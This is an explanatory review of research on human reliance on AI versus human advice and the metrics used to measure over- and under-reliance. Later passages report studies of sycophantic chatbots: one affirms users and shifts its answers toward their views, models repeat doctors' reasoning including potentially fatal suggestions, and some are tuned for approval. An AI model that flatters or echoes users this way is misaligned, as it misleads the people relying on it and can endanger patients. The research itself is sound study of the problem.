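Hundreds of results since the aversion and appreciation papers bear on the same question. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they see the AI as more capable than people at the task and don't think the task needs to be tailored to an individual. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer may meet only the first, because patients can accept that a system is more accurate and still feel that it will overlook what is particular about them.

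To test this, coders rated each situation for AI's perceived capability and for the need for personalization. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much responses typically vary). In the other situations, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

Qin and colleagues also divide the situations into four groups at the median ratings. Positive numbers in the table favour AI. The last column gives the range in which the true effect in a new study of that kind should fall 80 per cent of the time.

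| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personalization | Average preference | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

The averages fit the account, but every range includes zero, so people could still show aversion to a new AI advisor on a task in the top row, or appreciation for one on a task in the bottom row.

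People prefer AI when they think it is more capable, as one would expect. Comparing the top two rows is more informative. AI is rated high on capability in both, but people favour it only when the task seems impersonal. This interpretation still assumes that the coders judged each situation as the participants did. If coders thought AI was better at a task and participants disagreed, the participants' aversion to AI would be mistaken for a desire for personal treatment.

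The meta-analysis has other limits as a guide to advice-taking. Many of its studies concern robots, job interviews or news articles and don't measure how far anyone moved toward advice. It includes attitudes as well as behaviour, and some of the groups show signs of publication bias. Its newest article dates from 2022, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to today's chatbots. The two conditions may still matter, but people have since seen AI do many more things, and tasks that once belonged in the bottom rows of the table may now belong higher up.

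Other recent meta-analyses find an average preference for humans. *Not all AI is created equal* pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found consumers slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. It argues that this aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results and also found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average.

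These reviews disagree about whether people react better to AI with a body. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative reactions to robots and other AI with a body. But *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), MIT Sloan's summary of the work by Qin and colleagues, reports that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body. The reviews may have drawn on different robots doing different jobs. Until someone reconciles the two findings, neither is a safe basis for predicting how people will treat a particular machine.

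Jin, Yang and colleagues, in *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, distinguish bystanders, who evaluate advice without having to act on it, from decision-makers, who have to accept or reject it. Other reviews often combine the two roles. In their meta-analysis, they found no significant difference between human and AI advice among bystanders, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

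AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives an example in which people rate an AI-generated health plan as highly as a human one but are more likely to adopt the human's. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that AI does better on measures of attitude than on measures of behaviour. The example is harder to reconcile with the judge-advisor experiments, where people actually revise their answers and often move further toward the algorithm than toward a person. One likely reason is that a task such as guessing a stranger's weight has a correct answer and no consequences for the judge's life, so it feels remote even to the person answering.

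### Chatbots as advisors

A chatbot can explain its advice and respond to objections, but it can also tell people what they want to hear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with a chatbot and with a person. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without a discussion. The experimenters truthfully told participants who had an advisor whether it was a chatbot or a person.

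Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and its advice as more convincing, each by at least 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between participants who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who got no advice (£30.40).

The chat logs help explain both results. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisors. It shared more facts and gave more reasons, so participants may have been rewarding effort that they would also have appreciated in a person. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors, and an advisor who endorses a participant's plan gives them little reason to change it. When advisors suggested an amount, the averages were almost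 the same, at £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for people.

This was not because the chatbot and the human advisors had the same view of the question. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation its answers moved toward the user's position. Treating the model's stand-alone answer as "the advice" would therefore have badly misdescribed what participants heard.

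The conversations could have influenced donations even though the averages were equal, since some participants may have given more because of the advice and others less. The donation also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the chatbot too much.

Other experiments on AI advice about money and morals give mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite Leib and colleagues (2024), who found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from AI or a human. They also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people in economic games preferred human advice, which made them more generous than AI advice did.

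When a study compares real advisors, the advice differs as well as the source. Researchers can avoid this by giving the same advice two labels, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points out that a human advisor chosen to match an AI's recommendations is not a typical human advisor, which may distort participants' beliefs about where the advice came from. It also reanalyses data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who labelled equivalent advice as human or AI, and finds that people revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels. Label experiments therefore measure what people assume about AI, while live conversations measure how they respond to one particular system and one particular group of people.

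### Neither preference shows whether reliance is right

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation usually describe a comparison between two advisors. Whether people rely too much on either advisor depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an algorithm's advice should get a weight of 0.2 and a person's should get 0.6. A judge who gives them 0.3 and 0.5 shows algorithm aversion because she gives the algorithm less weight than the person, yet she still gives the algorithm too much weight and the person too little.

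In a real example of the opposite case, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm based on 314 participants. The average weight was 0.24 for the single person and 0.34 for the algorithm, so people showed appreciation. But the ideal weight was 0.5 for one person's estimate and almost 1 for an average of 314 estimates. People therefore underused the algorithm more, falling short of the ideal by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the single person.

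In the experiments that introduced the term "algorithm appreciation", judges gave good advice too little weight whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from a person, so they did not trust the algorithm too much. Researchers sometimes overlook this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of chatbots that keep giving wrong advice, describes algorithm appreciation as being "overly trusting".

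Treating aversion to algorithms as a fault to correct carries a similar risk. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found that they reduced it, with an average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, and one promising method is to tell them how many others found it useful. That helps if the algorithm is better than the person using it, but a bad algorithm can also be popular, and the same message could then lead people to follow wrong advice.

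People can also prefer algorithms with or without good reason. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted health and behaviour, on average, about 10 per cent more accurately than people. A judge who knows this has some reason to favour an unfamiliar algorithm on a similar task, but another judge may favour it only because its answer looks official.

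## How is reliance measured when the answer is a choice and not a number?

Many decisions have no halfway point. A loan officer approves an application or refuses it, and a juror votes guilty or not guilty. If a judge and an advisor choose different answers, the judge can only keep hers or switch, so her weight of advice on that case is either 0 or 1. If they choose the same answer, the weight is undefined because there is no difference between their answers. Researchers therefore count cases, and their results depend heavily on which cases they count.

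### A hundred cases

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an advisor's answer to each, and then gives her final answers.

| | Cases | Judge switches | Judge keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree at first | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| They disagree and the advisor is right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| They disagree and the judge is right | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. In this example it is (70 + 12 + 3)/100, or 85 per cent, and the remaining 15 per cent is the override rate. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the judge changes to the advised answer. Her switch rate is 15/30, or 50 per cent, which is also her average weight of advice over the cases where that weight is defined.

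Most of the agreement in this example is coincidence, because the judge had already given the advisor's answer 70 times before she saw it. A second judge might agree with the advisor at first in only 40 cases and switch in 45 of the other 60. Her agreement rate is also 85 per cent, but her switch rate is 75 per cent, and the advice changed three times as many of her answers. As long as judges keep the answers they already share with the advisor:

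agreement rate = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate

This gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85 for the first judge and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85 for the second. A researcher who knows only the total can't tell how much of it is due to influence.

Coincidence alone can produce a high agreement rate. If two people each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 questions in 100 and both wrong on 1, so they will agree on 82 without hearing each other's answers.

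### Right and wrong switches

The switch rate measures influence, but it would be the same whether the advisor was right in all 30 disagreements or in none. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that separate the two kinds of disagreement:

correct switches = switches to the advisor's answer / cases in which only the advisor was right at first = 12/20 = 60%

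correct refusals = refusals to switch / cases in which only the judge was right at first = 7/10 = 70%

They call the first "relative AI reliance" and the second "relative self-reliance". Both measures leave out cases where the judge's first answer matched the advice. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advisor or on herself. If she changes it, it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes what she did. When a question has more than two options, the measures also leave out cases where the judge and the advisor first gave different wrong answers.

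The two figures are most useful together. They add up to 100 per cent for any judge who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. Always switching gives 100 and 0 per cent, never switching gives 0 and 100, and tossing a coin gives about 50 and 50. The judge in the example scores 60 and 70, a total of 130, because she switches in 60 per cent of cases when the advisor is right and 30 per cent when he is wrong. That gap is evidence of discrimination, although it might come from knowing when her own answer is likely to be wrong rather than from spotting bad advice.

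Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews and the system was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the system's answer, and the other also saw highlighted words that had influenced that answer.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
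|---|---|---|
| Correct switches | 30% | 39% |
| Correct refusals | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People switched to the advice in 30 per cent of cases when it was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72 per cent of cases in which people refused wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it and rely on themselves, but these people also refused most of the right advice. In the group that saw highlighted words, the switching rates were 39 and 31 per cent, a larger but still small gap.

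Some researchers report the same information as error rates. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) defines over-reliance as the share of disagreements with wrong advice in which the judge switches, and under-reliance as the share of disagreements with right advice in which she doesn't. The judge in the example would score 30 per cent for over-reliance and 40 per cent for under-reliance. In the study, doctors made diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each case. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. A single switch rate would have shown that doctors switched more when they trusted the assistant more, but not that this helped them in some cases and hurt them in others.

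These measures need many cases because each uses only part of the data. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people who answered logic questions in batches of six, and the AI system was wrong on two questions in each batch. A participant's rate of correct refusals for a batch could therefore only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and it was undefined if she had got both of those questions wrong on her own. Averages over many participants can still be informative, but a single participant's score is very rough.

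### One name, several denominators

"Over-reliance" has several definitions besides Srinivasan and Thomason's. To compare them, suppose that in the 70 initial agreements, the judge and the advisor were both right 60 times and both wrong 10 times. The advice would then be right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| Which cases go in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13/100 = 13% | 8/100 = 8% |
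| All cases with wrong advice (for over-reliance) or right advice (for under-reliance) | 13/20 = 65% | 8/80 = 10% |
| All initial disagreements | 3/30 = 10% | 8/30 = 27% |
| Initial disagreements with wrong advice, or with right advice | 3/10 = 30% | 8/20 = 40% |

The same judge's over-reliance rate ranges from 10 to 65 per cent, depending on the denominator. Over-reliance looks like her main problem in the first two rows, and under-reliance does in the last two. According to Schemmer and colleagues, researchers often use the kind of denominator in the second row. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses the third in its formulas.

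The first two rows give higher figures for over-reliance because they include the 10 cases in which the judge and the advisor made the same mistake independently. A hospital that wants to know how many of the AI system's errors its doctors fail to catch should still count those cases, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis whether or not the advice caused it. But they aren't evidence that the advice misled anyone.

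*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the names that three groups of researchers give to the same outcomes. When the judge, the advisor and the final answer are all wrong, the outcome is "over-reliance" in the oldest vocabulary and "detrimental reliance" in that of Cabitza and colleagues, who study whether technology dominates its users. Schemmer and colleagues have no name for it. Cabitza and colleagues also use "beneficial over-reliance" for a switch from a wrong answer to a right one, which most other researchers would consider a success.

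Cabitza and colleagues compare odds instead of shares. Their measure of automation bias divides the odds that a case is a switch from right to wrong by the odds that it is a correct refusal. The judge in the example has a value of (3/97)/(7/93), or 0.41. Casolin and colleagues explain that a value above 1 would mean the system tends to draw people into accepting its mistakes. A matching measure of aversion divides the odds of wrongly refusing advice by the odds of correctly switching, which gives (8/92)/(12/88), or 0.64.

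None of these measures has a set value that counts as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the final answers are more accurate than either the judge's or the advisor's alone. In the example, the judge alone gets 70 right, the advisor alone gets 80, and 79 of the judge's final answers are right, so she falls short of this standard. She would have done slightly better by always switching to the advice, though her rate of correct refusals would then have been 0. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if nobody can detect the advisor's errors, a judge should follow whoever is more accurate on average.

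Measuring over- and under-reliance also requires knowing the right answers, and the results can depend heavily on which answers are treated as right. In the 2026 study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 51 people judged medical images with an AI system's help. Under the images' original labels, 15.6 per cent of the judgments counted as over-reliance. Under an independent radiologist standard, applied only to the 27 of 50 images that were unambiguous, the figure was 7.8 per cent. A little under half of the drop came from the new labels, and the rest from leaving out the other 23 images. The new labels changed 101 cases of over-reliance into agreement with right advice, and 51 cases of apparently sound agreement into over-reliance.

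### Advice at once or after a first answer

Researchers can calculate the agreement rate, the override rate and the first two rows of the table of denominators without knowing the judge's first answer. The switch rate, the paired measures and the last two rows require that answer, so researchers need a two-stage design to calculate them. In a one-stage design, the judge sees the question and the advice together and answers once. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call the two-stage design "sequential" and the one-stage design "concurrent". They note that many real systems show their recommendation immediately because this is simpler and saves time. Most experiments therefore measure reliance under different conditions from those in which people will use the system.

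If researchers record the judge's first answer, they can calculate every measure in this section from the same data. They can also estimate how accurate she could have been if she had combined her answer with the advice as well as possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have her own prediction so that they can make this estimate. If there are several advisors, researchers must also decide what counts as the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a two-stage experiment with panels of up to five AI advisors and recorded the majority's answer. People over-relied more when the advisors largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

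But asking for a first answer can change how people use advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles that tempt most people into a quick wrong answer. One group had no help. Another could immediately click prepared prompts to get correct guidance from ChatGPT. The third could first try each puzzle alone and then saw it again with the same prompts.

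| Group | Correct answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33% | – |
| Help at once | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then help | 67% | 1.33 |

The third group got only 38 per cent right on the first attempt, so its members were probably not much better at puzzles to begin with. Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that answering first helps people notice a conflict between their intuition and the AI's answer, which makes them think harder. Trying a puzzle may also have convinced people that they needed help. They may also have benefited from seeing each puzzle twice, which can't be ruled out because no group did that without ChatGPT.

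In this experiment, people who could answer first used the advice more. In the studies of numerical estimates described earlier, by contrast, judges stayed further from the advice after committing to an estimate. One difference is that people in the puzzle experiment had to ask for help, while judges usually receive advice automatically. The puzzle experiment also can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice, because ChatGPT's guidance was always right. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which answering first could reduce over-reliance but possibly increase under-reliance. A switch rate from a two-stage experiment may therefore be too high or too low for a workplace where advice appears immediately.

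### Estimating the missing first answer

Tejeda and colleagues developed a statistical model that estimates how often people switch in a one-stage design. Their participants sorted blurry images into 16 categories, with advice from an AI system in some blocks of trials and without it in others. The model uses the unaided trials to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty. It calculates from these estimates the chance that a given person would have classified a given image correctly without help.

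The model then assumes that people keep an answer that matches the advice, and that they switch with some probability when it doesn't. Suppose a participant would recognise a certain kind of image 60 per cent of the time without help, and the advice is right. The chance that her final answer is right is then:

0.60 + 0.40 × switch probability

If she is right 80 per cent of the time with the advice on screen, the switch probability must be 0.5. The calculation uses the earlier formula for the agreement rate, with an estimate in place of the missing initial agreement.

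Wrong advice is more informative about reliance when there are many options. If the participant is wrong 40 per cent of the time and her mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories, she will make the same mistake as the AI system less than 3 per cent of the time by chance, so almost any agreement with its errors comes from its influence. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, she would agree with the wrong advice 40 per cent of the time by chance.

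In the full model, the switch probability depends on the participant's confidence, the AI system's confidence, and which of three versions of the system she works with. To check the results, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second experiment with a two-stage design that let them observe switches directly. The patterns were similar to those inferred from the model. This suggests that asking for a first answer did not greatly change how people used advice on this task, unlike in the puzzle experiment.

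The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model predicts what people would have answered alone. In the 100-case example, an initial agreement of 70 per cent implies a switch rate of 50 per cent. If the model predicted 75 per cent initial agreement, the estimated switch rate would fall to 40 per cent, and if it predicted 65 per cent, the estimate would rise to 57 per cent. The model also assumes that every participant formed her own answer before considering the advice. Someone who copied the advice without looking at the image would appear to switch very often, so even an accurate estimate of switching can't establish abdication.

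Later models relax some of these assumptions. Li and colleagues studied people who predicted whether patients had diabetes. Their model uses unaided decisions to estimate how much weight people give each fact about a patient, then estimates how advice changes those weights. It allows for people who distrust the AI system and move away from its answer, and it predicted decisions better than the alternatives they tested. But without a person's first answer, the model has to assume that they would have decided as an average person does. Boidot argues that the account of reliance in Tejeda and colleagues' model needs refinement to explain some unexpected results, and proposes a revised version.

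### Which measures do researchers use?

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used a two-stage design, at least in part, and four used a one-stage design.

| Measure | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Correct switches | 10 |
| Correct refusals | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
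| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy when judge and advisor disagreed at first | 5 |

Raees and Papangelis conclude that accuracy, agreement rates and switch rates can't show on their own whether reliance was appropriate. Their counts probably understate how often researchers depend on these measures, because they excluded studies that used no others. Their list of formulas also inverts weight of advice, so a judge who moved a quarter of the way to the advice would score 4 instead of 0.25.

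They also criticize the evidence behind the figures. Twenty of the 22 studies tested people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system. Researchers have studied over-reliance more than under-reliance, and few have tracked how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system.

Most of these measures also assume that each question has one right answer and that the judge either accepts or rejects the advice. Neither assumption holds when someone uses a chatbot to draft a report. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance by comparing how people worked with AI to how they might have worked without it. People with higher scores tended to do worse on questions about what they remembered, but the correlation was weak (−0.145, compared with −0.101 for the best other measure tested). Some people who used AI to learn relied on it heavily and still remembered a lot, so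 a cut-off for over-reliance based on the other users would not have suited them.

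## Why can a high agreement rate not tell warranted deference from abdication?

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an advisor who is right on 90 of them. Both follow the advice 92 times, so both have an agreement rate of 92 per cent and an override rate of 8 per cent. Ana rejects seven of the advisor's ten errors and one right answer, and gets 96 questions right. Ben rejects eight right answers and none of the errors, and gets 82 right, eight fewer than the 90 he would have got by following all the advice.

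The agreement rate depends only on how many recommendations a judge rejects, while her accuracy also depends on which ones. When there are two options, a judge who rejects a wrong answer gains a point compared with following all the advice, and a judge who rejects a right answer loses one:

judge's right answers = advisor's right answers + errors rejected − right answers rejected

For Ana this is 90 + 7 − 1 = 96, and for Ben it is 90 + 0 − 8 = 82.

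### The range of accuracy at one agreement rate

At best, every answer the judge rejects is an error, and at worst, every one is right. So if she follows the advice at least as often as it is right, her accuracy must lie within this range:

lowest accuracy = advisor's accuracy − override rate

highest accuracy = advisor's accuracy + override rate

For Ana and Ben, that means anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent.

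Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time. If people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent. If they follow it 90 per cent of the time, the range is 56.7 to 76.7 per cent. The paper gives 43.3 to 77.7 per cent for this second case, but that must be a slip, because overriding 10 per cent of recommendations can't move people's accuracy more than 10 points from the system's own. The general formula in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the corrected figures.

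A judge who follows advice less often than it is right rejects more answers than there are errors, so she must reject some right answers. The table covers both situations for an advisor who is right 90 per cent of the time. The last column gives the expected accuracy of a judge who can't tell right advice from wrong and so rejects both at the same rate.

| Agreement rate | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Rejecting at random |
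|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% | 82% |
| 92% | 82% | 98% | 83.6% |
| 97% | 87% | 93% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Below an agreement rate of 80 per cent, a judge does worse than this advisor even if she rejects every error. In the last column, people who can't tell right advice from wrong also become more accurate just by following more of it. An organisation that sees agreement and accuracy rise together may therefore think its staff have become better at using the advice when they have only become more compliant.

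Accuracy alone can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the recommendations of a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, and who are themselves right half the time. One kind of explanation leads them to follow 30 per cent of the recommendations, and another leads them to follow 90 per cent, yet both raise their accuracy to 60 per cent. With the first explanation, people reject all the system's errors along with many of its right answers. With the second, they accept all its errors, and the few recommendations they reject are correct.

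A pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues found something similar. They asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with advice from an AI system that was right on eight. One group also saw the system's predicted profit or loss for each decision. The reported figures imply that this group followed about 80 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 74 or 75 per cent in the other two groups. All three groups were right about 66 or 67 per cent of the time. The group that saw predicted profits followed a few more right recommendations and a few more wrong ones, which cancelled out. With so few participants, the differences between groups could be due to chance.

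A researcher who knows the advisor's accuracy, the agreement rate and the judge's final accuracy can work out how many of the advisor's errors the judge rejected. Ana rejected eight answers and finished six points above the advisor, so seven of the eight must have been errors. Schoeffer and colleagues use the same three figures to score the quality of reliance from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible at a given agreement rate, to 1, for the highest. When the judge follows advice at least as often as the advice is right, the score is the share of rejections that were justified. Ana scores 0.875 and Ben scores 0.

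Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the score to compare studies of different AI systems. Such comparisons need to account for the advisor's accuracy, because a judge who rejects advice at random scores about 0.1 if the advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.33 if the advisor is right two-thirds of the time. A score of 0.33 would therefore be evidence that the judge can tell good advice from bad in the first case, but evidence of guesswork in the second.

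All these calculations assume two options. If there are more, a judge can reject one wrong answer and choose another, so the highest accuracy is harder to reach.

### Two judges who follow everything

Final accuracy is enough to tell Ana from Ben, but it can't distinguish between judges who never reject anything.

Suppose Carla and Dev each follow all 100 recommendations from an advisor who is right on 90. Carla first checked 1,000 of the advisor's earlier answers to similar questions and found that about 900 were right. She knows she gets about 70 per cent right on her own and has found no way to spot the advisor's errors, so she follows every recommendation and checks a new batch of results each month. Dev accepts whatever appears on the screen without checking the advisor's accuracy.

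Carla's reliance is warranted deference and Dev's is abdication, but both have an agreement rate of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent. Recording their own answers before the advice arrives wouldn't help to tell them apart. If those answers happened to be the same, Carla and Dev would also have the same switch rate and the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

Now suppose a change in the questions reduces the advisor's accuracy to 60 per cent. For the first month, Carla and Dev both fall to 60 per cent. Carla then sees the new results, goes back to her own judgment and rises to 70 per cent, while Dev stays at 60. If the advisor had never got worse, their results would have stayed the same, and no rate could have shown how differently they would respond.

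Raees and Papangelis take a stricter view. They say that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well but are not relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. That is a fair description of Dev. But Carla has good evidence that the advisor is better than she is, and she would probably make more mistakes if she started overriding recommendations to prove her independence.

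Carla's evidence could also be second-hand. A nurse who has never seen a system's error rate may know that her hospital tests it every month and would warn staff about a problem. That gives her some grounds for following the system, and she would stop if a warning came. A colleague may know nothing about the tests and ignore any warning. Until a warning came, the two nurses' records of agreement with the system could be identical.

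### Easy cases and costly disagreement

A high agreement rate may also arise without deference or abdication. When cases are easy, most agreement occurs because people reach the same answer as the advice on their own.

Suppose an insurance officer decides 100 claims without looking at the advice. Eighty are routine, and both she and the advisor get them right. Her answer matches the advisor's on half of the 20 difficult ones, so her agreement rate is 90 per cent. If 95 of the next 100 claims are routine, the rate rises to about 97 or 98 per cent, although she is still ignoring the advice.

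Agreement is also high when one answer is nearly always right. If 97 of 100 patients are healthy, a doctor and a screening system that each call every patient healthy will agree every time, and both will miss the three who are ill.

People may also follow advice they think is wrong because disagreeing means extra work and possible blame. Suppose the insurance officer has to write a justification each time she overrides a recommendation, and her manager blames her if the override turns out badly. Nobody blames her for following a bad recommendation. She is 80 per cent sure that one claim deserves a different decision. By following the advice anyway, she avoids both writing a justification and a 20 per cent chance of being blamed.

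An officer in that position might follow every recommendation and still be able to list the ones she thinks are wrong. She still judges the recommendations, but her decisions no longer depend on her judgment. If the manager dropped the form and stopped assigning blame, the officer's agreement rate might fall immediately, with no change in her ability or in the quality of the advice.

### Advisors that echo the judge

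So far, the advice has not depended on the judge's opinion. But a judge often gives a chatbot their opinion before it answers, and the chatbot may adapt its answer to that opinion. If it does, they agree because the judge has influenced the chatbot.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, studied 70 doctors who diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to analyse each case independently. Some doctors entered their own diagnoses with the case, while others let the system go first. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent when it had gone first. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial and the sample is small, but the gap is very large.

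Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the same effect more directly by giving models each case both with and without a doctor's reasoning. They used 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models, and told the models to do their own analysis. A model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 65.8 per cent of runs without the doctor's reasoning and 93.5 per cent with it. Most of this agreement would have occurred anyway, but more than a quarter of the runs reached that level only after the model had seen the doctor's reasoning.

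Agreement of this kind can accompany better or worse advice. When the doctor's reasoning was expert and included the right diagnosis, models listed that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Lopez and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from copying. When the doctor's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, models listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average, though GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. A hospital's agreement rate could therefore change when it replaced one model with another, even if its doctors behaved exactly as before.

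The misleading reasoning also included harmful suggestions for what to do next. On average, models repeated about a third of the suggestions that medical raters thought could lead to a patient's death. A doctor who made such a suggestion and then found it in the system's answer might take it as a second opinion. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the share of potentially fatal ones from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent.

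Instructions to a chatbot can also change how often it agrees with users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions where the user had already stated an opinion. On one set of questions, it agreed with the user 71.7 per cent of the time without added instructions, 54.8 per cent when told to put accuracy first, and 89.5 per cent when told to put agreement first. In a separate study, people who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users may therefore raise agreement without giving them a better reason to rely on it.

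To see why an echo is poor evidence, suppose a judge is 70 per cent confident in a yes-or-no answer. An independent advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time gives the same answer. The advisor would agree with her 80 per cent of the time if she were right and 20 per cent if she were wrong, so her confidence should rise to:

(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.56/0.62 ≈ 0.90

If the advisor repeats whatever she says, it agrees whether she is right or wrong. Both probabilities are then 1, and her confidence should stay at 0.70.

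People don't always make this correction. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three had to be even, and everyone first saw 2-4-6. Participants told a chatbot their guess, received another set that fitted the rule, and could then revise the guess. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12. That set fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow.

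Of the participants who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sets of even numbers. Yet the first group became more confident in their guesses. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become too confident if the chatbot chose examples to fit her guess and she believed they were a fair sample.

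The effect also appears in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, about disputes in which most outsiders thought the participant was in the wrong. Participants who received affirming replies from an AI system were more convinced that they were in the right than those whose replies did not side with them.

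But a chatbot that favours a person's view can still change her mind. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 economic tasks, such as choosing investments or sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who first leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

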